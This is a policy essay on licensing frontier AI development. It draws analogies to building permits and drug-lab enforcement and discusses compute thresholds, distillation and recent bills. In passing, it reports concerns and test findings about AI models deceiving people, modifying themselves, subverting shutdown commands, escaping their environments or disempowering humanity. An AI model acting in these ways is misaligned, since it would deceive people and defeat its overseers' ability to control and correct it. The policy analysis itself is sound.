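# Licensing, inspection and criminal enforcement for building advanced AI

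## Construction permits and drug raids as models for controlling AI development

Under proposals to license AI development, a company would need the government's permission before building an AI system above a certain level of power, and building one without it would be an offense. The proposals concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached. Their supporters borrow from existing law on construction permits and illegal drugs. An AI law on these lines would treat a cooperative company roughly like a builder who submits plans for an apartment block, waits for approval and lets inspectors in during construction. It would treat a secret project roughly like a methamphetamine laboratory, which police have to find before they can get a warrant, search the place and arrest the people who run it.

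### From chips to release

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the development of a frontier model into three stages: setting up the hardware, training the model and deploying it. The hardware is a data center with thousands of AI chips, which are specialized processors for training and running large models. Some AI companies own their chips, and many rent them from Microsoft, Google or Amazon. The model begins as a structure of random numbers with no abilities. During training, the chips process an enormous amount of data, usually by predicting the next word or piece of a word, and adjust the numbers to improve the predictions. The result is a file of numbers called the model weights, which make up the trained model, so anyone who copies the file has the model. To deploy the model, the developer either keeps the weights on its own servers and offers access through a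 website or software interface, or publishes the weights for anyone to download and alter.

A government could step in at any point along this path. It could restrict who buys the chips, as export controls already do for some foreign buyers. It could require the owner of a data center to report the site or to hold a license for hosting large training runs. It could also require a permit before a particular run starts, security measures for the weights, or tests and approval before release. Smith, a policy analyst at the research organization RAND, uses Microsoft and OpenAI to illustrate a system with three licenses. Microsoft would hold a license for its data centers, OpenAI would apply for a second license to train a model in one of them, and OpenAI would need a third to offer the finished model to customers. A lighter design would require only the release license, which would depend on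 how safely the developer trained the model.

Waiting until release to regulate a model is risky because its weights are easy to copy and share. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, give the example of LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta shared the weights only with researchers who applied for them, but within a week users had posted the file on several websites. Running a trained model costs far less than training one, so many more people can misuse a dangerous model than could have built it. A license that covers only the public launch would also miss earlier uses, because developers often use a model internally or test it on a small scale well before then (Anderljung et al. 2023).

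### Permission before the act, liability after it

Several legal instruments come up in this debate under loosely used names. They differ mainly in whether an official can refuse.

- A *disclosure duty* obliges a developer to hand over information, such as test results or a description of a planned training run. The developer may go ahead whatever the information shows.
- *Registration* obliges a developer to enter its name and activities on an official list. In the plain form of registration, the official who keeps the list cannot turn anyone away.
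- A *license* is legal permission, granted in advance, for an activity that is otherwise forbidden. A *permit* is a license for one particular project, such as one building or one training run. The official can refuse it, attach conditions or take it back.
- A *ban* forbids the activity to everyone, and there is nothing to apply for.

Statutes do not always use the terms this way. American drug companies "register" with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), but the DEA can refuse them, so their registration is effectively a license.

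Liability applies after someone suffers harm, when a court decides whether the developer must pay. A regulator that fines companies for breaking safety standards also acts after the fact, though it need not wait for an injury. Smith traces support for licensing to a worry that some advanced AI could cause severe harm, which makes rules that apply only afterwards look inadequate. Damages are little use if the harm is too large for any company to pay for. But licensing imposes delay and expense on every applicant, including the many whose projects would have hurt nobody. Smith warns that excessive rules could entrench a few powerful companies, and Anderljung and colleagues have the same concern about small entrants. A legislature can also combine licensing with liability, so that people can still sue a licensed developer.

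Requiring permission to develop a product is less common than licensing the product itself, but it has precedents. Anderljung and colleagues cite experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone may test them in the United States, and the Federal Select Agent Program for dangerous germs and toxins. Most people who possess those agents must register with the government, undergo security risk assessments and submit to inspections.

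### The construction permit

American building law usually starts from a model code. The International Code Council's *Legal Aspects, Permits, and Inspections* explains that the Council, an association that publishes such codes, drafts the text, and a state or city then adopts it as law and sets up a department to enforce it. The department's head is the building official.

The owner first submits construction documents, including drawings. The department checks them against the code and issues a permit if they comply. Except for listed kinds of work, a city ordinance published by eCode360 forbids anyone to erect, enlarge, move or demolish a building without first getting a separate permit for each one. A permit covers only the work shown in the approved documents, and under the City of Hendersonville's code, a person who builds in violation of them faces penalties.

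Building inspections follow the order of construction, so that inspectors see each layer before the next one hides it. The Town of Floyd's *Routine Inspections* begins with a visit to the proposed site. The inspector then checks the footings before the concrete is poured, the foundation before backfill, the framing before the utilities, the plumbing and wiring before the insulation, and the insulation before the walls are closed. The building official can order further inspections. The City of Bluefield's *Required Inspections for construction pursuant to the International Residential Code (IRC)* also lets the official accept reports from approved outside agencies.

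If the work departs from the code, the official can issue a stop-work order, which halts construction until the builder corrects the fault. Nobody may use the building until it has passed a final inspection and received a certificate of occupancy. The official also approves utility connections, and an owner who disagrees with a decision can go to a board of appeals. According to the International Code Council's *2009 International Building Code Commentary*, the designer is responsible for a safe design and the contractor for following the plans, while the official only reviews what they propose and build.

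Much of this applies easily to AI. The application would describe the data center, the planned training run and the precautions. Smith proposes that developers test a model's capabilities at regular intervals during training, and these tests correspond to the staged inspections. An order to halt the run corresponds to the stop-work order, and a release license corresponds to the certificate of occupancy.

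Plan review works poorly for AI because nobody can tell from a training plan what the finished model will be able to do, whereas an engineer can calculate from a drawing whether a beam will hold its load. Anderljung and colleagues report that a model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more computation and data, while particular abilities can improve quite suddenly. Researchers dispute how real those jumps are, but even without them, a general-purpose model might do too many things for anyone to test them all. An official who approves a training plan would therefore be approving the developer's precautions without knowing what the model will be able to do.

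Another difference is that a building that fails inspection stays where it is, whereas someone can steal the weights of a model that fails its tests. A building also changes little once people move in, which is partly why the Council's commentary can distinguish the building code from a maintenance document with periodic inspections. But customers and developers keep altering a released model by training it on new data or connecting it to new tools, and some of these changes add abilities that the original tests didn't cover. Smith therefore wants license conditions that continue after release, such as monitoring a model's inputs and outputs.

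### Enforcement against drug laboratories

Congress passed the Controlled Substances Act, the main federal drug statute, in 1970. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025), describes it as two overlapping schemes, one that registers people who handle drugs lawfully and one that criminalizes trafficking outside the registration system.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, anyone who makes or distributes a controlled substance must register every year, with a separate registration for each principal place of business. The DEA grants registration if it judges that this serves the public interest. Registrants must keep records of what they make, receive and sell, count their stocks every two years, guard against theft, and report suspicious orders, such as those of unusual size or frequency. The aim is a closed system in which a registered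 person can account for every dose until it reaches a patient or is destroyed.

The same statute also regulates drug ingredients, an approach known as precursor control. Makers and distributors of "List I" chemicals must register too. The list includes ephedrine, iodine and white phosphorus, which are used to make methamphetamine but also have lawful uses, so Congress chose to track them rather than ban them. Sellers must record and report their transactions and observe limits on sales to a single buyer, and the DEA sets annual production quotas for ephedrine. Possessing a listed chemical is a crime if the holder knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, that someone will use it to make an illegal drug. These rules cover few firms. Of the DEA's 2,043,866 registrants in 2023, only 220 were chemical manufacturers, 221 importers, 318 distributors and 160 exporters. The AI counterpart of a listed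 chemical is the AI chip, which also has many lawful uses and which large projects need in quantity.

The DEA may inspect registrants, and it intends to visit the makers of the most tightly controlled drugs once a year. If a registrant refuses entry, the inspector normally needs a warrant. To get one, the inspector must show a judge that the inspection serves a valid public interest in enforcing the statute, but need not suspect anyone of a crime.

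A hidden drug laboratory is not registered or inspected annually, so criminal investigators handle it instead. They start with a lead, such as a tip, an informant or unusual chemical purchases, and gather evidence until they can show a judge probable cause to believe that a particular place contains evidence of a crime. Once the judge issues a search warrant, they enter, seize the chemicals, equipment and drugs, and send samples to a forensic chemist. Prosecutors then bring charges.

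The two schemes carry different penalties. A careless breach of the registration rules is generally a civil matter, while a first knowing breach by an individual carries up to a year in prison. Distributing large quantities of drugs such as heroin or methamphetamine carries ten years to life in prison, with fines of up to $10 million for a person and $50 million for an organization. Attempt and conspiracy are also crimes.

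Registration does not protect people who abuse it from prosecution. In *United States v. Moore* (1975) the Supreme Court upheld the trafficking conviction of a registered doctor who had handed out large amounts of methadone after inadequate examinations. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022) the Court held that once defendants produce evidence that they were authorized, the government must prove that they knew they were acting outside their authorization or intended to. If Congress wrote an AI statute the same way, a licensed company that carried out an unapproved training run could face the same charges as a secret project, but prosecutors would have to show that its people knew the permit did not cover the run.

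### Why the proposals combine them

A permit system depends on builders who want to be legal and sites that officials can see. The owner of an apartment block needs tenants, electricity and usually a loan, and a building without a certificate of occupancy is nearly worthless. Large AI companies meet both conditions fairly well, since they have investors and customers to lose, and a data center with thousands of chips is hard to overlook. But refusing a release license does not stop a group that plans to use its model in secret, because it doesn't need official approval.

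Drug raids are designed for offenders who hide, and they depend on officers recognizing the crime scene when they arrive. Officers can usually recognize a methamphetamine laboratory because the chemicals are out of place and a chemist can identify the product, which is itself illegal. A room full of AI chips looks the same whether the training run inside is lawful or not. Investigators would need to know what the chips were computing, how much computation the run had used and whether a permit covered it. Seizing model weights also achieves less than seizing drugs, because other copies may remain after police take the disk.

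Neither model works alone. Permits miss everyone who declines to apply, and investigators planning a raid need a permit system to tell them what to look for, because an AI training run is illegal only if it lacks a permit. Likewise, making a controlled substance is a crime only where the drug statute does not authorize it. The threat of prosecution also gives hesitant companies a reason to apply. Ingredient records, which for AI would cover chips, connect the two models. If a regulator knows who bought AI chips and which data centers have reported theirs, investigators can start with chips that appear in the sales records but at no reported site. This is how the combination would work in theory, but drug law has never ended illegal manufacture.

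### The calls for licensing in 2023

The idea gained wide public attention on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Altman proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the requirements would cover both development and release. Senators of both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported the idea of a federal AI agency at the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

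Anderljung and colleagues made the fuller argument the same year. They wanted expert bodies to write safety standards, reporting requirements to keep regulators informed about frontier development, and ways to enforce compliance, with licensing as the strictest option. They wrote that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and that requiring it for the models of 2023 could be too burdensome. They also thought that governments first needed better standards and more expert staff, or the industry might capture its regulator. Several of the paper's contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, companies that would have had to apply for such licenses and could also have gained from rules that kept competitors out. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that regulation can strengthen incumbents.

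On September 7, 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework for AI legislation. The text from Blumenthal's office calls for a "licensing regime" under an independent oversight body, though it would require companies to "register". It covers developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Their licenses would depend on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants, and injured people could sue. *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the framework as proposed and not enacted.

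These earlier proposals included little criminal enforcement. The senators' framework has no prison term for building a model without a license, and Anderljung and colleagues mention criminal sentences only in passing, as a penalty for fraud under securities law. They were writing mainly about known companies that might cut corners. Altman had changed his position by May 2025, when he told the Senate that the country should "keep doing the things that have worked for so long", testimony that Fortune (2025) called "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier. Bills in Congress in 2025 and 2026 again addressed what developers must show the government.

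## Which AI projects would need a permit

A licensing law must specify whether it licenses the purchase of chips, the data center, the training run or the finished model. That choice determines who must apply, since many data center owners never train a frontier model and many developers own no data center.

### Buildings, chips, models and training runs

Data centers are the easiest of these to find. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on March 25, 2026, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers on the day it became law. It covers any site whose operator develops or runs AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or the wiring to deliver 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Connected sites under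 common control count as one.

A 20-megawatt site is large enough for frontier work. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, and performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. The site could power about 14,000 of them. Together they would take just under seven months to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training compute at which several laws and bills begin to apply.

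The halt would last until Congress passed further laws and one of them expressly lifted it. Those laws would have to provide for federal approval of AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers, and give affected communities the right to approve or reject each new data center. The ban would therefore be replaced by permits for both data centers and AI products. The Secretary of Energy could check compliance with subpoenas and inspections. The bill sets no fine or prison term, and its main sanction is to make future permits depend on compliance. The Commerce Department would also have to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws.

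Controlling data centers misses some frontier development and covers much else. Existing data centers could keep running, so a company with chips already installed could still start its largest training run after the bill passed. Yet a liquid-cooled scientific supercomputer above 20 megawatts would count as an AI data center even if nobody used it for AI, and so would a large site that only answers customers' questions with models trained elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing trends, estimates that the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Requiring a license to buy chips would affect even more organizations, including university departments that want a few dozen, unless the law set a minimum quantity.

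Senator Hawley's bill of September 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), would prohibit anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without taking part in a federal testing program. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so the prohibition does not address theft or misuse before release. The duty to take part in the program starts earlier, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to begin a training run.

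The training run is the best fit for a construction permit because it creates the dangerous model, and developers plan it in advance, so an official can refuse permission before it starts. Training runs range from a student's exercise to a project that occupies a whole data center for months, so the law needs a way to identify the large ones. Nearly every proposal uses a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

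### How a compute threshold works

For a language model, a developer can estimate training compute from two planned quantities:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

C is the number of arithmetic operations. The parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and the tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly four more.

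Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta published in 2024, is about this size. The total is more than three times a threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of a threshold of 10^26. The developer would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with the same model. For designs that use only part of the model for each token, the formula counts only the parameters in use.

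*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) lists the legal advantages of using training compute as the measure. Developers can estimate it before training, and officials can verify it afterwards. It is also objective, which matters if the penalty is prison, because courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague. Because the largest training runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold spares small companies and academics. The paper also acknowledges that compute is an imprecise guide to how harmful a model may be.

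To check the figure, an inspector who knew only how many chips a developer had used, and for how long, would have to assume a speed for each chip. Chips work faster on numbers stored with fewer digits, usually about twice as fast when the length is halved. Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the difference at 4.4 times for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. The same chips running for the same month could therefore have performed very different numbers of operations, and the inspector would need the developer's software records to know how many.

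Existing laws and bills mostly use one of two thresholds for training compute, 10^25 or 10^26 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives examples of both. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include those trained with more than 10^25 operations. The American AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule from January 2025, used 10^26 to define "controlled models", but the Commerce Department announced that May that it would rescind the rule. California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, also uses 10^26. The official text of S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, uses the same number but lets the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition by rule.

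Newer proposals favor the lower figure. In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause work on "advanced" AI and then require companies that build or sell it to hold a federal charter. Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, reports that the sponsors' summary defines advanced systems as those trained on 10^25 or more operations. In June, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, recommended the same threshold in its proposals for testing and disclosure rules. Of all these measures, only the Sanders and Casar bill would require developers to get permission before building.

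### Frontier models below 10^26

A threshold of 10^26 operations now misses models that a licensing law would presumably be meant to catch. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also confirmed that the figures include training after the first stage, as backslashN reported.

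Because the statement says only "most", it is consistent with larger totals for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, as Nesov points out. A 10^26 threshold may therefore still catch those models. Nesov had put the company's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations and lowered the estimate after the disclosure. If informed outsiders can be that far off, a regulator needs the developer's own figures.

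The main reason that strong models now need less compute is that training methods have improved. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured the rate. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale and then fitted the equation

capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k is the gain from using more compute and b is the quality of the training methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and the average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

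At that rate, a tenfold fall takes log 10 ÷ log 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. Work that needed 10^26 operations in December 2026 would need 10^25 by about March 2028, and 10^24 by the middle of 2029. But the estimate is very uncertain, because k is based on only three families of models, and the plausible range runs from no yearly saving to a fiftyfold one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold a year, at which a tenfold fall would take 25 months. It also estimates that computation per dollar grows about 1.3-fold each year as hardware improves. Cheaper hardware lets more people afford a given number of operations, but it doesn't change how many a model needs.

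Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that small developers gain much less from better methods than these averages suggest. They trained small models using the Transformer, the design behind current language models, and the LSTM, which it replaced. They also removed later refinements to the Transformer to measure what each contributed. Together, the refinements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one, and they extrapolated it to 352-fold at the scale of training in 2023. The switch to the Transformer and a later correction to the balance between model size and data together account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

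This is reassuring about amateurs, but less so about well-funded groups just under a threshold. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew by about 63 percent for every 4.1-fold increase in compute, or slightly more than doubled with each tenfold increase. If other improvements behave the same way, a developer using 10^25 operations gets nearly half the benefit that one using 10^26 gets, while a group using 10^20 gets about a hundredth. The evidence is also limited, because the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters and the study covers nothing after 2023.

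The pattern may not last either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that improvements may have favored large runs because developers were making their runs larger. If runs above 10^25 required a permit, companies that wanted to avoid applying would have a reason to look for methods that work well in smaller runs. However, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that leading companies may keep their improvements to themselves, which would slow smaller developers, though these would still catch up eventually as long as the field shared some progress. Anthropic's disclosure establishes what one company can already do with so little compute, but not how soon others could do the same.

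### Later training and copied outputs

The formula above describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as math or programming problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. This can make a model much more capable without any change to its pretraining.

Figures from Kaplan's article, which the Japanese site oaoage reproduces in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), give some idea of how much reinforcement learning can add to a model's capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On Anthropic's index of capabilities, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1, which had much more reinforcement learning, scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than either but scores 137, below o1. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move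 to reasoning models such as o1 was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which is the same as the gap between the two thresholds.

A law can partly address this by counting all the compute used to train a model. California's SB 53 adds the compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run. Under a permit system, this rule would also cover a developer who took a published model below the threshold and trained it past that threshold. Compute would still be an unreliable guide to ability, because an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add more or less ability than one spent on pretraining.

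Operations are harder to count when a developer uses distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a stronger model's answers. Suppose the smaller model has 30 billion parameters and trains on 2 trillion tokens that a 400-billion-parameter model produced. By the formula, its training takes 3.6 × 10^23 operations, one hundredth of what the earlier example needed. Producing the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, which adds 1.6 × 10^24. Even if a law required counting both, the total would be about 2 × 10^24, well under either threshold.

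The amount of ability that passes to the copy varies, but the effect is large enough that Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate. Counting the strong model's training compute toward the copy's total would catch these projects, but it would also catch every student who trains a small model on a chatbot's answers. Anthropic instead recommends that large developers monitor their services for unauthorized copying and have channels for reporting it to the government and to one another. This relies on the company whose model is being copied, and it doesn't help once that model's weights are public.

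### Triggers based on ability

An alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence by its capabilities. The bill would ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition has no compute threshold, so developers could not avoid it by using better training methods or distillation.

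But a capability trigger works much better for a release license than for a permit to begin training, because by release there is a model to test. A training plan does not reveal what the model will be able to do, so a developer could cross the threshold unintentionally. Prosecutors and defendants would also have ample room to dispute what "easily" and "broad range" mean.

OpenAI has proposed a measure that falls between compute and capability. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that developers compare their models by perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who called it much better than compute alone because it reflects gains in efficiency. Pachocki had in mind common limits that each company would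 promise not to pass until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A regulator could write such a limit into a permit and require training to stop for review when a model reaches it.

Kaplan doubts that perplexity could determine which projects need a permit. It does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, and according to oaoage's summary of the rest of the argument, developers could shift the number by changing the training data or the test format. A limit on perplexity would also push them toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Companies currently measure perplexity with their own software, so their figures are not directly comparable. An official test could make them comparable, but a low enough perplexity would still be at most a reason to examine a model more closely.

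A compute threshold is most defensible as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats it as a way to select models for evaluations and risk assessments, which then determine what precautions they need. In a permit system, the planned compute would determine who had to apply, and tests during training would determine how strict the conditions became. Anthropic expects that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

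### The cost of a lower threshold

A lower threshold of 10^25 would cover many of the missed Claude models, but also projects that add little danger. A company that today trained an equivalent of the 400-billion-parameter model in the example above would need a permit, even though Meta published a model of that size in 2024 that anyone can download.

Kumar and Manning forecast in April 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. That is far fewer than the Drug Enforcement Administration's two million registrants, but judging a plan for a frontier model takes rarer skills than checking a pharmacy's records. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to either handle many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time.

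Whether the threshold for a permit should rise or fall over time depends on what the permit is for. If the worry is a specific ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as methods improve, because models with that ability become cheaper to build but no less dangerous. If the worry is unknown abilities in models more powerful than any before them, the threshold should rise as budgets grow, so that only the newest and largest models need a permit.

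A threshold that keeps falling eventually covers ordinary businesses and universities. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 100,000 chips take about a month to perform 10^26 operations. In the same time, 10,000 chips can perform 10^25 and 1,000 chips can perform 10^24. Many companies and some universities can rent 1,000 chips. If the sixfold rate held, a regulator who wanted to keep covering the abilities that took 10^26 operations in late 2026 would have to lower the threshold to 10^24 by the middle of 2029.

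Anthropic's proposed duties would apply only to developers above 10^25 operations that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. The revenue or spending requirement spares startups and academics, and it suits testing and disclosure rules for known companies. It would work poorly in a law with criminal penalties for secret projects, since a hidden group reports no revenue and might spend far less than $1 billion.

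A law could also reduce the burden on smaller projects by requiring only notice of a planned training run above 10^25 operations, and a permit for runs above 10^26 or for models that tests had shown to be dangerous. Harmless projects would then lose little time. But a developer as efficient as Anthropic could build a frontier model after only giving notice, unless the official who received the notice had the power to stop the run and enough information to know when to stop it.

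## What a developer would have to show to get permission

If the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act became law, a developer planning a large training run would at first have nobody to apply to. Stan reports that the bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Sanders and Casar describe the department as a cabinet-level agency advised by a board of AI experts.

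### Applying under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A new agency can take years to write its rules. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau issued its main rule on mortgage lending in January 2013. If the AI department took the same two and a half years, and methods kept improving sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 6^2.5, or about 88, before anyone could apply. The pause would probably slow that progress by stopping the largest experiments, but research below the threshold and in other countries could continue. Some developers might then match the abilities of what had been an advanced model with fewer than 10^25 operations. The bill allows for this to some extent. Wilkins, of the technology site Futurism, reports that the head of the department could redefine "advanced" AI as the technology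 changes (Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*).

Once the rules existed, a company would apply for a federal charter covering the whole company rather than one project. The process would be similar to opening a national bank in the United States, where applicants submit a business plan to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which examines their money and managers and can attach conditions before giving final approval. According to Wilkins, an AI company would also have to give the department complete access to its digital systems and physical sites, including data centers.

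The company would then submit a plan for the specific model. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the department's rules must require such plans before development and final approval before public deployment. The rules would determine the contents, but a useful plan would at least state the intended compute, the training data, the site security and the points at which the developer would stop to test the model.

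Some dangerous abilities are easier to prevent at this stage than to remove later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material failed to teach the models the subject, and the filtering did little harm to their other abilities. A department could make such filtering a condition of starting. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and a model that can search the web might find such information itself.

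During and after training, the developer would have to show that the model lacked what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists three, which it describes as grounds for a ban: the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Stan, however, reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, so it is unclear whether a model that could modify itself would be refused permission. Sanders and Casar say that the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, which suggests that a developer could sometimes fix a model and try again.

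Read literally, a ban on these characteristics would exclude models that companies have sold since 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May of that year under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. Many current models can also deceive people when a tester gives them a reason to. The department would therefore have to decide how much help with weapons, beyond what a search engine gives, is too much, and how often a model may deceive people. If it set these limits at zero, few capable models could pass. If it set looser limits, most of the law's effect would come from the department's rules rather than the statute.

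The applicant would also have to show that the model was not itself superintelligent. The introduced text, as Stan describes it, covers systems that beat humans in most domains or tasks. This is narrower than the sponsors' early summary, since a model that only matches humans no longer counts. The department would still have to decide what a domain is. A model might beat nearly everyone at mathematics, programming and medical diagnosis but be bad at running a warehouse, and whether it counted as superintelligent would depend on how finely the domains were divided.

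Final approval is tied to public deployment, so a company could use a finished model for its own research while its application was pending. The sponsors want the agency to monitor frontier systems at every stage, so its rules could also cover internal use. A developer that has already trained the model would still have much more to lose from a refusal than one with only a plan.

### Where the Act stands

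Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on September 23, 2026. Resistbot's *No More Blank Checks for AI*, a petition to members of Congress, gives the bill's numbers as H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Associated Press nevertheless gave it "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). President Trump has resisted calls for more government oversight of AI.

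The Democrats' victory in the November elections improved the bill's prospects, though Wilkins notes that moderate Democrats may not support it. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and if the bill had not passed by then, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it with a new number and take it through committee again. If both chambers passed it, the president could still veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

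### Earlier licensing designs

Two advocacy groups published fuller licensing plans in 2024. ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, proposed three licenses in *A Narrow Path*: one for operators of large data centers, one for developers training powerful models, and one for new applications of approved models. The third would let an official reconsider a model when someone gave it new tools or a new purpose, whereas Smith's third license covers the release of the model itself. But many more companies would have to apply under ControlAI's plan, because many more build products on models than train them.

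*A Narrow Path* would also forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems, systems that can break out of the environment in which their developer runs them, and the use of any system without a valid justification of its safety. These prohibitions resemble the Act's precursor characteristics, but the last one puts the burden of proof more plainly on the developer, because inconclusive evidence would not be enough.

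The Center for AI Policy's model bill, the *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. It would sort AI systems into tiers by how much concern they raise and require permits for the upper tiers and for large clusters of hardware. Developers of specialized systems, such as weather forecasting or fraud detection, could use a fast-track exemption. The bill starts with permits rather than an open-ended pause, so a developer's wait would depend on its own application. The fast track also addresses the complaint that a large scientific model can exceed a compute threshold without being able to do anything dangerous.

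### Laws and bills that demand less

Current American laws do not require frontier developers to get permission. California, New York and Illinois have relied mainly on disclosure. Under California's SB 53, a developer above the compute threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, but no official decides whether the framework is good enough. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

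New York came closer to regulating the decision to release a model. In 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and made the law similar to California's, though developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Even the original version would have let developers judge the risk themselves instead of applying for a license, and the state would have had to dispute that judgment in court afterwards.

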